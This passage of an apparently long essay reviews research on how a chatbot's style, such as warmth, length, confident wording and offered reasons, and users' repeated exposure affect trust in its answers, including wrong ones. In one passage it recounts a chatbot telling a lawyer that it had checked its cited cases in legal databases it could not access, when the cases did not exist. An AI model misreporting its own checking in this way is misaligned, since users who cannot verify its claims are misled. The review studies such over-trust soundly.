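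Most readers would notice a wrong date in an account of a medieval trade dispute only if they already knew the correct one or looked it up. Medical advice can be as hard to judge, because people often recover after bad advice and sometimes fail to recover after good advice.

Even people who work in health care miss many errors. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested ASHAs, who are community health workers in India, on cases with little ambiguity. They could tell correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent, since they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. They did not follow about 15% of the correct answers, so an answer that seems wrong is not always an error.

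Users may carry trust from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. Nobody can ask a model every question, so people see how it answers some and draw conclusions about others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes this with a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), which is how likely a person thinks model f is to answer question x correctly once they have seen its answer to question x′.

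The paper shows that a model can be better on every question and still make more mistakes in use, because its successes can lead people to rely on it for tasks where it is still unreliable. Suppose an older model fails at calculus and gets 80% of invoice totals right. Its user sees it fail at calculus, concludes that it is bad with numbers, and uses it only for spelling, where it almost never makes mistakes. A newer model solves the calculus problem and gets 85% of invoice totals right. Its user reasonably assumes that anything good at calculus can add, so she gives it her invoices, and 15% of the totals are wrong.

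An assistant's uniform tone could make this worse. When a bookkeeper asks her accountant about a rash, the accountant may hesitate or send her to a doctor, and she can tell from his manner that the question is outside his field. An assistant may discuss the rash in the same tone it uses for invoices, which could make the two questions seem more alike than they are, though the paper did not study style.

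### Philosophers on trusting chatbots

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) argues that many of the methods people use to judge other sources fail with chatbots. One of these methods is to test a source on what you already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This normally works because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where yours did.

Magnus asked ChatGPT questions about the philosophy of science. It could give a good account of inductive risk, a widely discussed topic. But it often answered badly when asked next about the related but obscure James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, and once said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knew only about inductive risk might have trusted its answers about the thesis too.

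These tests used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and later models are far more accurate. The argument is weaker for those models but still holds, because ten correct answers about invoices are poor evidence that an assistant will be right about rashes. It doesn't undermine the arithmetic above, which concerns answers to a single kind of question.

Magnus also considers judging a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually learn a field's language along with its content. Like the fluency heuristic, this method depends on a correlation between the cue and the quality being judged. That correlation breaks for a language model, which learns to write like an expert whether or not it gets the content right.

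Magnus's other argument, that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only language and has no concern for truth, seems less persuasive, since a thermometer has no concern for truth either and people rightly believe a good one. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, treat beliefs based on a model's output as a kind of instrumental belief, like those formed by reading an instrument, though they note that a conversation differs from a reading on a dial. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, instead models AI systems as testifiers, giving people information much as witnesses do. On either view, a user can still ask how often the source has been right.

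Heersmink and colleagues worry that users will find this hard to judge. They accept that language models are generally accurate. But most users can't see the training data or how the model works, and the conversation flows so smoothly that some users trust the model without good reason. Practice presumably makes the conversation flow more smoothly still, without showing users any more of how the model works.

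Gulati and Oliver contrast trust that a system earns through reliability with trust "manufactured by design features". Factory operators learn a machine's limits through training. Certification and set procedures also support their trust. Chatbot users rely more on fluent language, apparent empathy and ease of use. Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots to skilled salespeople, who win trust on behalf of their employers. If the comparison is fair, a chatbot resembles the marketing that Reber and Unkelbach excluded from their defence of fluency. By contrast, the Prindle Institute, an ethics institute, suggests in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* that people surrounded by deceivers may trust a chatbot because it seems to have no agenda, though a chatbot without an agenda could still be wrong.

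Earned and manufactured trust often occur together, though the distinction is still useful. Gulati and Oliver say that trust in factory machines also grows through repeated exposure, alongside checks on performance, and that people trust chatbots partly because chatbots "work" for them, which may reflect a real track record. The bookkeeper's trust may be partly earned and partly manufactured. It is earned to the extent that she would have trusted the assistant less if it had made more mistakes.

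### Nobody can check everything

One could argue that the bookkeeper has to rely on cues such as familiarity. An article in The Conversation observes that people can't verify everything they hear, so they regularly trust friends, strangers, experts and institutions. If she verified every deadline, the assistant would be of little use to her, and if she ignored every cue, she could hardly choose between sources. Magnus acknowledges that checking takes time and attention, and expects that people who consult chatbots will often look no further.

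This justifies relying on some cues, but it doesn't make a familiar voice a good cue. A user can also check some answers rather than all or none. In the worked example, ten checks raised the user's confidence from 50% to 91%, and she could then read hundreds of similar answers without checking them, if she accepted an occasional error.

The ten checks have to test whether the assistant's answers are correct. Magnus describes a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were genuine. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, but it had no access to those databases, and the cases did not exist. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better. It could help if they made different mistakes, but when they agree, a user can't tell whether they are all right or share the same error. The bookkeeper would learn more by looking up ten deadlines in the law itself.

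## Can an assistant's style raise trust in wrong answers at first meeting?

An assistant's style can raise trust in its wrong answers the first time someone uses it. Suppose new users accept 50% of an assistant's wrong answers when it writes plainly and 60% when it writes warmly. After eight months with the warm version, they accept 65%. Familiarity explains at most five points of the 15-point difference between 50% and 65%, because the warm style already had a ten-point advantage on the first day. Several experiments have measured such first-day advantages by showing people different styles in a single session.

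### A warm chatbot and a neutral one

The most direct test varied a chatbot's warmth and kept the facts the same. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. For the mirror question, some people saw the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others saw a wrong one, Asian elephants. The researchers randomly assigned which questions got wrong answers and whether each participant had a neutral or a warm chatbot.

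The researchers produced the warm answers by having a model rewrite the neutral ones. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could also question the chatbot, search the web or consult other AI tools. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm rather than neutral (a log-odds difference of 0.72, p = 0.03). At that ratio, someone who would accept the neutral chatbot's wrong answers half the time would accept the warm chatbot's about two-thirds of the time. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with odds anywhere from 8% higher to nearly four times as high.

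Warmth increased agreement with right answers by almost as much as with wrong ones (0.66, p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because only that result was significant at the usual threshold. But because the two estimates are so close, warmth probably made people more willing to agree in general, rather than worse at spotting errors. The evidence for this general effect is at most suggestive, since the estimate for all answers combined was smaller and could be due to chance (0.47, p = 0.077).

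People with the warm chatbot did not score measurably worse, even on questions it got wrong. This is possible because agreeing with its wrong answer did not always lower a participant's score. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected that answer could still choose another wrong one.

Warmth also did not measurably change how often people checked answers. Eighty-two participants visited a non-AI website for every question, and 63 never did. The best predictor of checking was how much a person trusted chatbots in general. When that trust was one standard deviation higher, the odds of visiting a non-AI website were more than 90% lower. More trusting people were also less likely to consult another AI tool and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. People visited non-AI websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

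Yazan and colleagues call this attitude "prior trust", but they measured it after the task. Someone who looked up the mirror question and found the chatbot wrong may then have reported less trust, so low trust may be partly a result of checking as well as a cause of it.

The researchers call the effect of warmth indirect because it changed how often people sided with the chatbot when it was wrong, but not checking or accuracy. They suggest that people who found conflicting sources leaned towards the friendly one without noticing. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. This fits an unconscious influence but is weak evidence for one, since people may notice things they don't mention. The researchers did not test whether warmth mattered more when sources disagreed.

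### Longer answers and more confident ones

Length and confident wording can also change how much people believe an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Few participants had the expertise to judge the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had to rely mainly on the explanations. In one experiment, 179 people read explanations of three lengths, each worded to express low, medium or high confidence.

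Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Confidence also varied with the wording. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, people tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of that overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to asking easier questions could reasonably have expected better.

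Confident wording can also be informative. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which roughly measures its confidence. When the wording matched that measure, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In another experiment, an answer's word count did not predict how credible people found it. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, showed 190 people screenshots of chatbot answers about a trip to Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. But the researchers had tried to keep the answers similar in length, which left less variation to test.

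Their results on confidence agree better with those of Steyvers and colleagues. They had GPT-4 rewrite some answers to sound anxious, with added worries about the recipe and questions such as "okay?" and "right?". People rated these answers 4.58 out of 7 for credibility and the calm versions 5.20.

### Answers that come with reasons

The bookkeeper's assistant follows each answer with a short list of reasons. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether such reasons help people judge an answer or merely persuade them, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam but could rarely solve them. Each person saw a model's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The researchers randomly assigned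 25 people to each of five groups, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

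Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder conclusion. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by about four, or only about four judgements in a group that made roughly a hundred. The model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers only. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation.

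Persuasion is easier to see when the answers are grouped by whether people found the full reasoning helpful. People accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly when they called the reasoning helpful, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they called it unhelpful. But they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have found the reasoning helpful because they already believed its conclusion.

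Reasons are also more than style, because they add claims that a reader can assess. The same may be true of the longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested. A reader who becomes more confident after seeing three reasons instead of one may be responding to the content of those reasons, even if they are poor.

### Friendly, extroverted and human-like chatbots

People can prefer an adviser that serves them worse. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people play investors with particular needs, such as a steady income, and discuss companies with a chatbot. Some compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. Participants then rated the stocks, and the researchers checked how closely the resulting ranking matched a financial expert's.

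Participants preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and felt more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice. However, only part of a small sample compared the two personalities. The advisers also generated their replies live, so they may have differed in content as well as style.

Byeon and colleagues found the opposite for extroversion. Their participants rated extroverted answers 4.71 out of 7 for credibility and introverted ones 5.34. The results may conflict because the extroverted financial adviser was also told to be agreeable, and Byeon's participants rated agreeable answers more credible than disagreeable ones, at 4.83 compared with 3.81. The two studies also measured different things, since someone can feel at ease with a chatty adviser and still doubt its figures.

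Seeming capable appears to increase trust in a chatbot more than seeming friendly does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people each complete 18 interactions with a chatbot whose manner kept changing. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. On a seven-point scale, trust was 2.3 points higher for the most competent version than for the least competent, but only 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the coldest.

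Nearly all the gain in trust from warmth came between the lowest and middle levels, so making an already friendly assistant friendlier may add little. The researchers varied empathy for the other 57 people, whose trust did not depend on whether the chatbot seemed to share the user's feelings. These results don't show that people trusted wrong answers more, because the researchers collected ratings and did not count how many errors people accepted. The more competent versions may also have deserved more trust.

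One large experiment found no effect of human-like language on trust. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people a two-minute video of a first responder asking a chatbot about an emergency. The chatbot used either human-like or machine-like language, and participants received one of three levels of information about its reliability. At each level, average trust in the two versions differed by no more than 0.04 points on a seven-point scale.

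This was a weak test, because people hardly noticed the difference in language. They rated the human-like chatbot 3.09 out of 5 for human-likeness and the machine-like one 2.86. They also watched someone else's conversation, which may influence people less than taking part in one.

### When readers can't easily judge accuracy

Approval can also stay the same when the quality of the content changes. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) told 306 people that they were testing a system that translated English into Chinese and back. The researchers had actually prepared all the texts in advance. One set was a model's easy-to-read paraphrase of the original, and the other was a version that a researcher had revised to restore lost content. Participants saw the original beside the output and rated the translation's overall quality.

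For simple stories, people preferred the more faithful version, rating it 5.85 out of 7 compared with 5.27 for the paraphrase, and trusted the system more when they saw that version. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, they rated the two versions almost equally, at 5.23 and 5.21, even though the faithful version kept much more of the original wording. It scored 0.45 on a scale of shared vocabulary from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for the paraphrase.

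Readers could therefore recognise a faithful translation when the text was easy, but their ratings for the difficult text did not reflect how much of the original content the translation kept. They may still have noticed the lost content, since they gave only one rating for overall quality and may have valued ease of reading enough to offset the loss. Mao and colleagues also tested the two versions in different periods, so participants were not randomly assigned to a version.

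Readers with relevant expertise do not always favour a model's prose either. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to rate summaries of research papers. They rated human-written summaries edited by a model as the most trustworthy and summaries written entirely by the model as the least, though they could not reliably tell the types of summary apart.

All 69 participants had used language models before. If familiarity with model-written prose were enough to win trust, the summaries written entirely by the model should have done well. But the comparison can't rule out a smaller effect of familiarity. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small, and its summaries may have had weaknesses that outweighed any advantage from a familiar style.

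### Why none of this is a familiarity effect

The experiment on explanation length gives the clearest evidence that approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. Raters comparing two answers may therefore reward a style they have never seen before, which matters because developers use such preference ratings in training. But these studies varied only how appealing a style was, not how often people had encountered it.

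Yazan and colleagues showed different styles to people with similar past exposure. The ideal experiment would keep the style the same and compare people who differ in their past exposure to it. People could therefore have trusted the warm chatbot more even if past exposure had no effect.

People may tire of a style they liked at first, which is another reason to compare users with different past experience. Only trials that follow users for weeks can show whether warmth keeps its advantage. If it doesn't, subtracting the first-day figure, as in the example of the new users, would give the wrong answer. A better baseline is a group that first encounters the style later, after using another one.

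Each participant in Yazan and colleagues' study read six answers in one style, so the data give some evidence about the effect of brief exposure. Agreement with wrong answers was no higher on later questions than on earlier ones. But the survey took about 20 minutes on average, so this is weak evidence about the effect of months of use.

Participants were new to the particular chatbot they met, but 104 of the 199 used chatbots at least once a day. Many may already have known the neutral chatbot's style, which was GPT-4.1's ordinary manner. If that familiarity increased their trust in it, the experiment would have understated the appeal of warmth. If they were used to a more effusive assistant, familiarity could have increased their trust in the warm chatbot instead.

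People who used chatbots more often trusted them more, with a correlation of 0.33. The researchers left frequency of use out of their models of agreement, partly because it overlapped with trust, so their analysis does not show whether regular users were more easily swayed by either style. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". That trust could come from familiarity or from a good track record.

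## Do people stop checking a system they are used to?

Psychologists studied pilots' and machine operators' blind trust in automation long before anyone used a chatbot, and they distinguish two problems. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it has seemed to work. For example, a pilot might stop checking the fuel gauge because the autopilot has always managed the fuel. Automation bias means following an automated aid instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself, as when a pilot shuts down an engine because a warning light came on, without checking the engine's own instruments.

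Familiarity with a machine could cause either problem. But people may also skip checks because they are busy or because they think checking is the machine's job, and neither reason depends on how well they know the machine.

### Missed failures and wrong instructions

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. Forty people operated a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially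 worse than the second at catching the malfunctions the routine missed.

Both groups spent the same time with the routine, so time alone can't explain the gap. A routine that keeps changing gives people repeated reasons to look at it. But the delay of about 20 minutes suggests that people had to get used to the steady routine before they watched it less. The experiment varied how many malfunctions the routine caught, not how it presented them, so it can't show whether an AI assistant's constant style would also make people less watchful.

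When monitoring was people's only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. If they had missed failures simply because they believed the routine was infallible, they should have missed them here too. When they had other tasks, they were probably giving their limited attention to whichever seemed to need it most. The bookkeeper might likewise check a deadline on a quiet afternoon but not when she is hurrying to catch the post.

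Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment on two kinds of error that automated aids can cause. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission when they follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

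Students with the aid caught 59% of the unannounced events, while students without it caught 97% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or map would have shown that each one was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

They did this even though they underrated the aid. Its instructions were right 94% of the time, but students guessed about 82% on average. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. They rated their agreement after the task, so some may have been explaining what they had already done. Still, the results show that people can rely heavily on a system they expect to be wrong fairly often.

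The aid also improved students' overall performance. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Using it was therefore sensible, but the students who had it could have done even better by also watching the gauges.

The eight trials lasted little more than an hour in total, so people can make these errors without months of use. The results don't show that the errors increase with use, because the experiment compared students with and without an aid, and the totals combine all eight trials.

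Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that attention is central to both, and that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and some received training that warned them about both kinds of error. Across all groups, 51% of participants still missed at least one of six unannounced events.

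Experience with automation therefore does not reliably protect people from these errors. Whether more exposure also increases their trust is a separate question.

### Does trust follow accuracy or the number of encounters?

Several experiments have tracked people's trust in a system as they used it repeatedly, and some also varied how often the system was right. If repeated use alone builds trust, people's trust should increase even when the system is usually wrong.

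In *Second chance for a first impression* (2021), Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues asked 201 people to search for houses in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two tasks. In each task, only one of 12 houses met all the requirements, and finding it earned a 25 pence bonus. People could search by hand or ask an "intelligent system" for a suggestion, which they could check by opening the house's details. The system was either right or wrong for a whole session. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eight possible orders, such as right, wrong, right.

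Trust did not change with the number of sessions alone (p = 0.88), but it depended strongly on whether the system had been right. People whose system was right in all three sessions trusted it more than those whose system was right in only two. When the system was wrong every time, the share of people who asked for its suggestion fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last.

Their willingness to accept wrong suggestions is a more direct measure of over-reliance. The table gives the range across tasks and groups.

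| Earlier sessions | People who submitted a wrong suggestion after seeing it |
|---|---|
| None | 0–31% |
| One, in which the system was wrong | 0–20% |
| One, in which the system was right | 30–44% |
| Two, in which the system was right both times | 11% |

One good session seems to have made people more willing to accept bad advice in the next. But they were much less willing after two good sessions than after one, which suggests that this willingness didn't grow with exposure. Each percentage for the second and third sessions comes from at most 22 people, so part of the pattern may be chance. On balance, people in this study trusted the system more when its advice was accurate.

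The participants could see for themselves when a house was too expensive or in the wrong place, but the right prison sentence for a crime is harder to judge. Kahr and colleagues asked people to estimate sentences in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. The system was highly accurate for some people and less accurate for others. People trusted and relied on the accurate system more, and their trust in it rose significantly over the 20 cases. A second study produced similar results.

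This again suggests that accuracy matters more than contact. If contact had a large effect of its own, trust in the less accurate system should have risen too, unless the system's errors cancelled the gain. Kahr and colleagues also varied the style of the explanations that came with the advice. Human-like explanations increased reliance on the highly accurate system but not on the less accurate one.

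However, people who trusted the system in earlier cases also tended to trust it and rely on it in later ones. Trust could have become a habit, or it could equally be that some people were more trusting throughout.

People relied more on an AI system's advice over time in a series of studies on corporate credit ratings by Kyootai Lee, Wooje Cho and colleagues, who summarise them in the Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*. Over 30 rounds in three sessions, participants estimated a company's rating, received the system's advice and could then revise their estimate. They also received feedback on how accurate they and the system had been. Their first estimates gradually moved closer to the system's, and their accuracy improved.

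The change in first estimates is weak evidence of trust, because people who learn to rate companies well will come to agree with any accurate adviser, even one they ignore. Their growing reliance on the advice is better evidence, but the feedback gave them a good reason for it, since people who moved further towards the system's answer made smaller errors. Exposure and feedback increased together, so the studies can't separate their effects. People also kept giving extra weight to their own first estimates, so they never deferred to the system completely.

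### When one error outweighs a good record

People can trust two systems differently even when both make the same number of errors. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being military operators or social media moderators. Each person saw 14 images that an AI system had labelled as harmful or harmless. The system either made no errors or raised one false alarm, which varied in seriousness and came first, last or at a random point.

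Afterwards, people rated their trust in the system on a five-point scale. The average was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. When the error came last, the average was 2.72 if it was serious and 3.35 if it was minor. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the detailed comparisons, differences were clear only among people in the military role.

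Every system that made an error in this study was right about 13 of the 14 images, so neither accuracy nor the number of encounters explains the differences in trust between them. It is reasonable to trust a system less after a serious error, since similar errors could be harmful. Trusting it less because the error came last is harder to justify, unless the timing suggests that the system is getting worse.

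Tolmeijer and colleagues emphasise early experience instead. People whose system was right only in the first session reported more trust, on average, than people whose system was right only in the last. But these averages combine ratings taken after each of the three sessions, so a good first session could affect all three ratings and a good last session only one. People who change their minds gradually would produce this difference even if they gave the first session no special weight.

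*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, concludes that people became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, and that their trust could recover even when this was not appropriate. The thesis combines the legal experiments with research on logistics, including a study in which people planned deliveries with an AI system in four sessions over two weeks. It also includes interviews with professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years.

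This comes close to the hypothesis, but a good record can also justify tolerating an error. A system that makes its first error after 200 correct answers is probably more reliable than one that makes its first error after nine. To show that exposure itself biases people, researchers would have to find that people also became more tolerant of systems that kept making errors.

### When trust falls with use, and when it doesn't

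People's trust in a system can fall over hundreds of encounters. In a study by Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, an automated system improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials. Users' trust fell throughout, even after the system became perfectly reliable. The lab says trust typically keeps falling when a system is less than about 70% reliable, while users can keep some trust in more reliable systems.

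The researchers suggest that people, who got no direct feedback on their performance, learned early on to ignore the system and so never noticed that it had improved. If so, not checking a system can preserve distrust as well as trust. Someone who gave up on an early chatbot because of its mistakes may still distrust a much more accurate one years later.

This is strong evidence that contact doesn't always increase trust. Familiarity could still have had a small positive effect that the early errors outweighed.

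In four experiments reported in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified images with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Some sorted abstract figures by rules that nobody had explained to them, while others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or fake. The advice became much less accurate midway through the experiment. Peters and Scharlau expected trust to fall, but participants reported more trust and less distrust after the decline. Telling participants to remain sceptical did not change this, and it made their performance worse.

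One possible reason is that many participants didn't notice the errors. A fake face can be much harder to spot than an overpriced house. But the experiment had a final phase after the bad one, so some of the rise may reflect relief that the advice had improved again.

These differences fit Jones and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's record affected students' trust only when the students learned the correct answers. Frequent errors seem to reduce trust when people can see them, but trust may stay high or even rise when errors are hard to see. Peters and Scharlau's results don't show whether familiarity causes the rise.

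### Looking for faults and trusting more

Deliberately testing a chatbot might help people keep their trust in line with its accuracy. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants could talk to it freely and flag any issues. They held 551 conversations, about two each, mostly on problems and topics related to their everyday use of chatbots.

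Participants who looked for faults in a chatbot often failed to find the ones they expected. Afterwards, they considered it more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found any faults. Even people who were sceptical at first could quickly come to trust it more. People who began with more trust were less likely to flag problems.

*Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland article about the research, says that many participants tested the chatbot with their own trick questions and took its success as a sign of reliability. But they tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still have subtle social biases, and its refusal isn't evidence that it will get the bookkeeper's invoice deadlines right.

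Perhaps participants trusted the chatbot more because looking for faults and finding none is weak evidence that it has few. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be fair or biased, and her questions would expose a fault 10% of the time if it is fair and 30% of the time if it is biased. If she finds no fault, the probability that it is fair rises to 56%, and if she finds one, the probability falls to 25%. By this reasoning, people who found faults should have lost trust, but on average they didn't.

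Their expectations could explain this. Someone who expects half of a chatbot's answers to be unfair, and finds that only one in ten is, has found a fault but still has reason to think better of the chatbot. The people who found faults probably included more sceptics, because those who trusted the chatbot at the start flagged fewer problems. Since people were not randomly assigned to find a fault, comparing those who did with those who didn't is not a fair test of how finding one affects trust.

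Alternatively, contact with the chatbot may increase trust regardless of what people find, which would explain more directly why trust rose in both groups. Trust also seemed to rise in *From Fixed to Flexible*, where people weren't looking for faults, though that comparison was weak.

Even if contact with the chatbot raised trust, familiarity may not be the reason. In two conversations, people also learn that a chatbot is quick, polite and useful. Tolsdorf and colleagues think trust rose because participants relied on surface cues, particularly performance and usefulness, and treated the answers as deliberate and reasoned. The University of Maryland's article also lists a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations as cues. All of these can impress someone who has never used the chatbot before.

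The most plausible explanation is that participants' trust rose mainly because the chatbot was more helpful and less obviously flawed than they expected. Looking for faults and finding none probably contributed, but it can't easily account for the whole result. An experiment could separate these two effects by asking some people to look for faults and others just to chat. If trust rose equally in both groups, that would suggest looking for faults had not increased it.

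### Checking and skill over months of use

Most of these experiments lasted hours or days. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% (of 21 people) in the first survey to 96% (of 23) in the last.

In the last survey, 74% said they would use AI for a difficult problem, more than for simple or very complex ones. Yet people had become less confident that they could verify solutions to difficult problems. On the most complex problem, 48% of answers were correct, and people overestimated their accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

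People who doubt that they can verify an answer recognise a risk, even if they underestimate it, so they are not complacent in the usual sense. They may use the assistant because they have no better option. Many also consulted other sources. The share who thought about a problem, searched the internet, asked ChatGPT and then worked further on the answer rose from 14% to 39%. Searching before asking the chatbot may help people spot errors in its answer, but it is not the same as checking the answer afterwards.

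This was a small pilot study without a comparison group, and people joined and left between surveys. The researchers did not test whether the changes could be due to chance. The results therefore can't show that regular use made people less able to verify answers.

In a four-week MIT study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They discussed their judgements with an AI system and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average during the sessions with AI, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy had fallen by about 15 percentage points from its level at the start.

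MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that the researchers classed one-fifth of participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. This is the most direct sign in these studies that people check less as they get used to a chatbot. But most participants did not fit this pattern, and the qualitative analysis that identified it can't show what caused it. The AI's help may have made independent judgement seem unnecessary, regardless of how familiar its style was.

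Unaided accuracy may also have fallen because participants tired of the task or because the later news items were harder. The study used only about 50 news items. Participants tended to do better alone later when the AI had asked them guiding questions about the news than when it had simply given them answers.

If regular use does weaken people's skills, they will notice fewer of an assistant's errors, and a long run without visible errors will be weaker evidence of its accuracy. They may not realise that their skills have weakened. MIT News reports that about a quarter of participants in one study felt they were getting better at detecting fake news, even as performance declined.

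## What happens to liking, trust and reliance over weeks with one chatbot?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that came close to the first phase of the ideal experiment, in which people spend weeks with a randomly assigned style. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some had a warm chatbot that behaved like a would-be friend, and others had a cold, formal one.

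### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The researchers changed the model's internal processing rather than telling the chatbot to be friendly or formal, because users can undo such an instruction by asking for a different manner. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers before it produces the next word. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cold in each pair, and used them to calculate another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector at one of the middle layers made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold replies more likely.

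They could also add or subtract half the vector, or leave it out. This gave them five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from −1 (the coldest) through 0 (its ordinary manner) to +1 (the warmest). The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and expressed interest in a continuing relationship. In a separate check at slightly stronger settings, simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation. The steered versions shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point warmth scale, while models following written instructions shifted by about four points.

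The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, people rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100.

After the first conversation, people rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings for the warm and cold versions differed by only 0.22 points on average over the month, and that difference did not change reliably with time.

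People liked the mildly warm version (+0.5) most, and the warmest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of +0.28, so many users of ordinary assistants may already be getting close to the level of warmth people like most.

### Does mere exposure explain the change?

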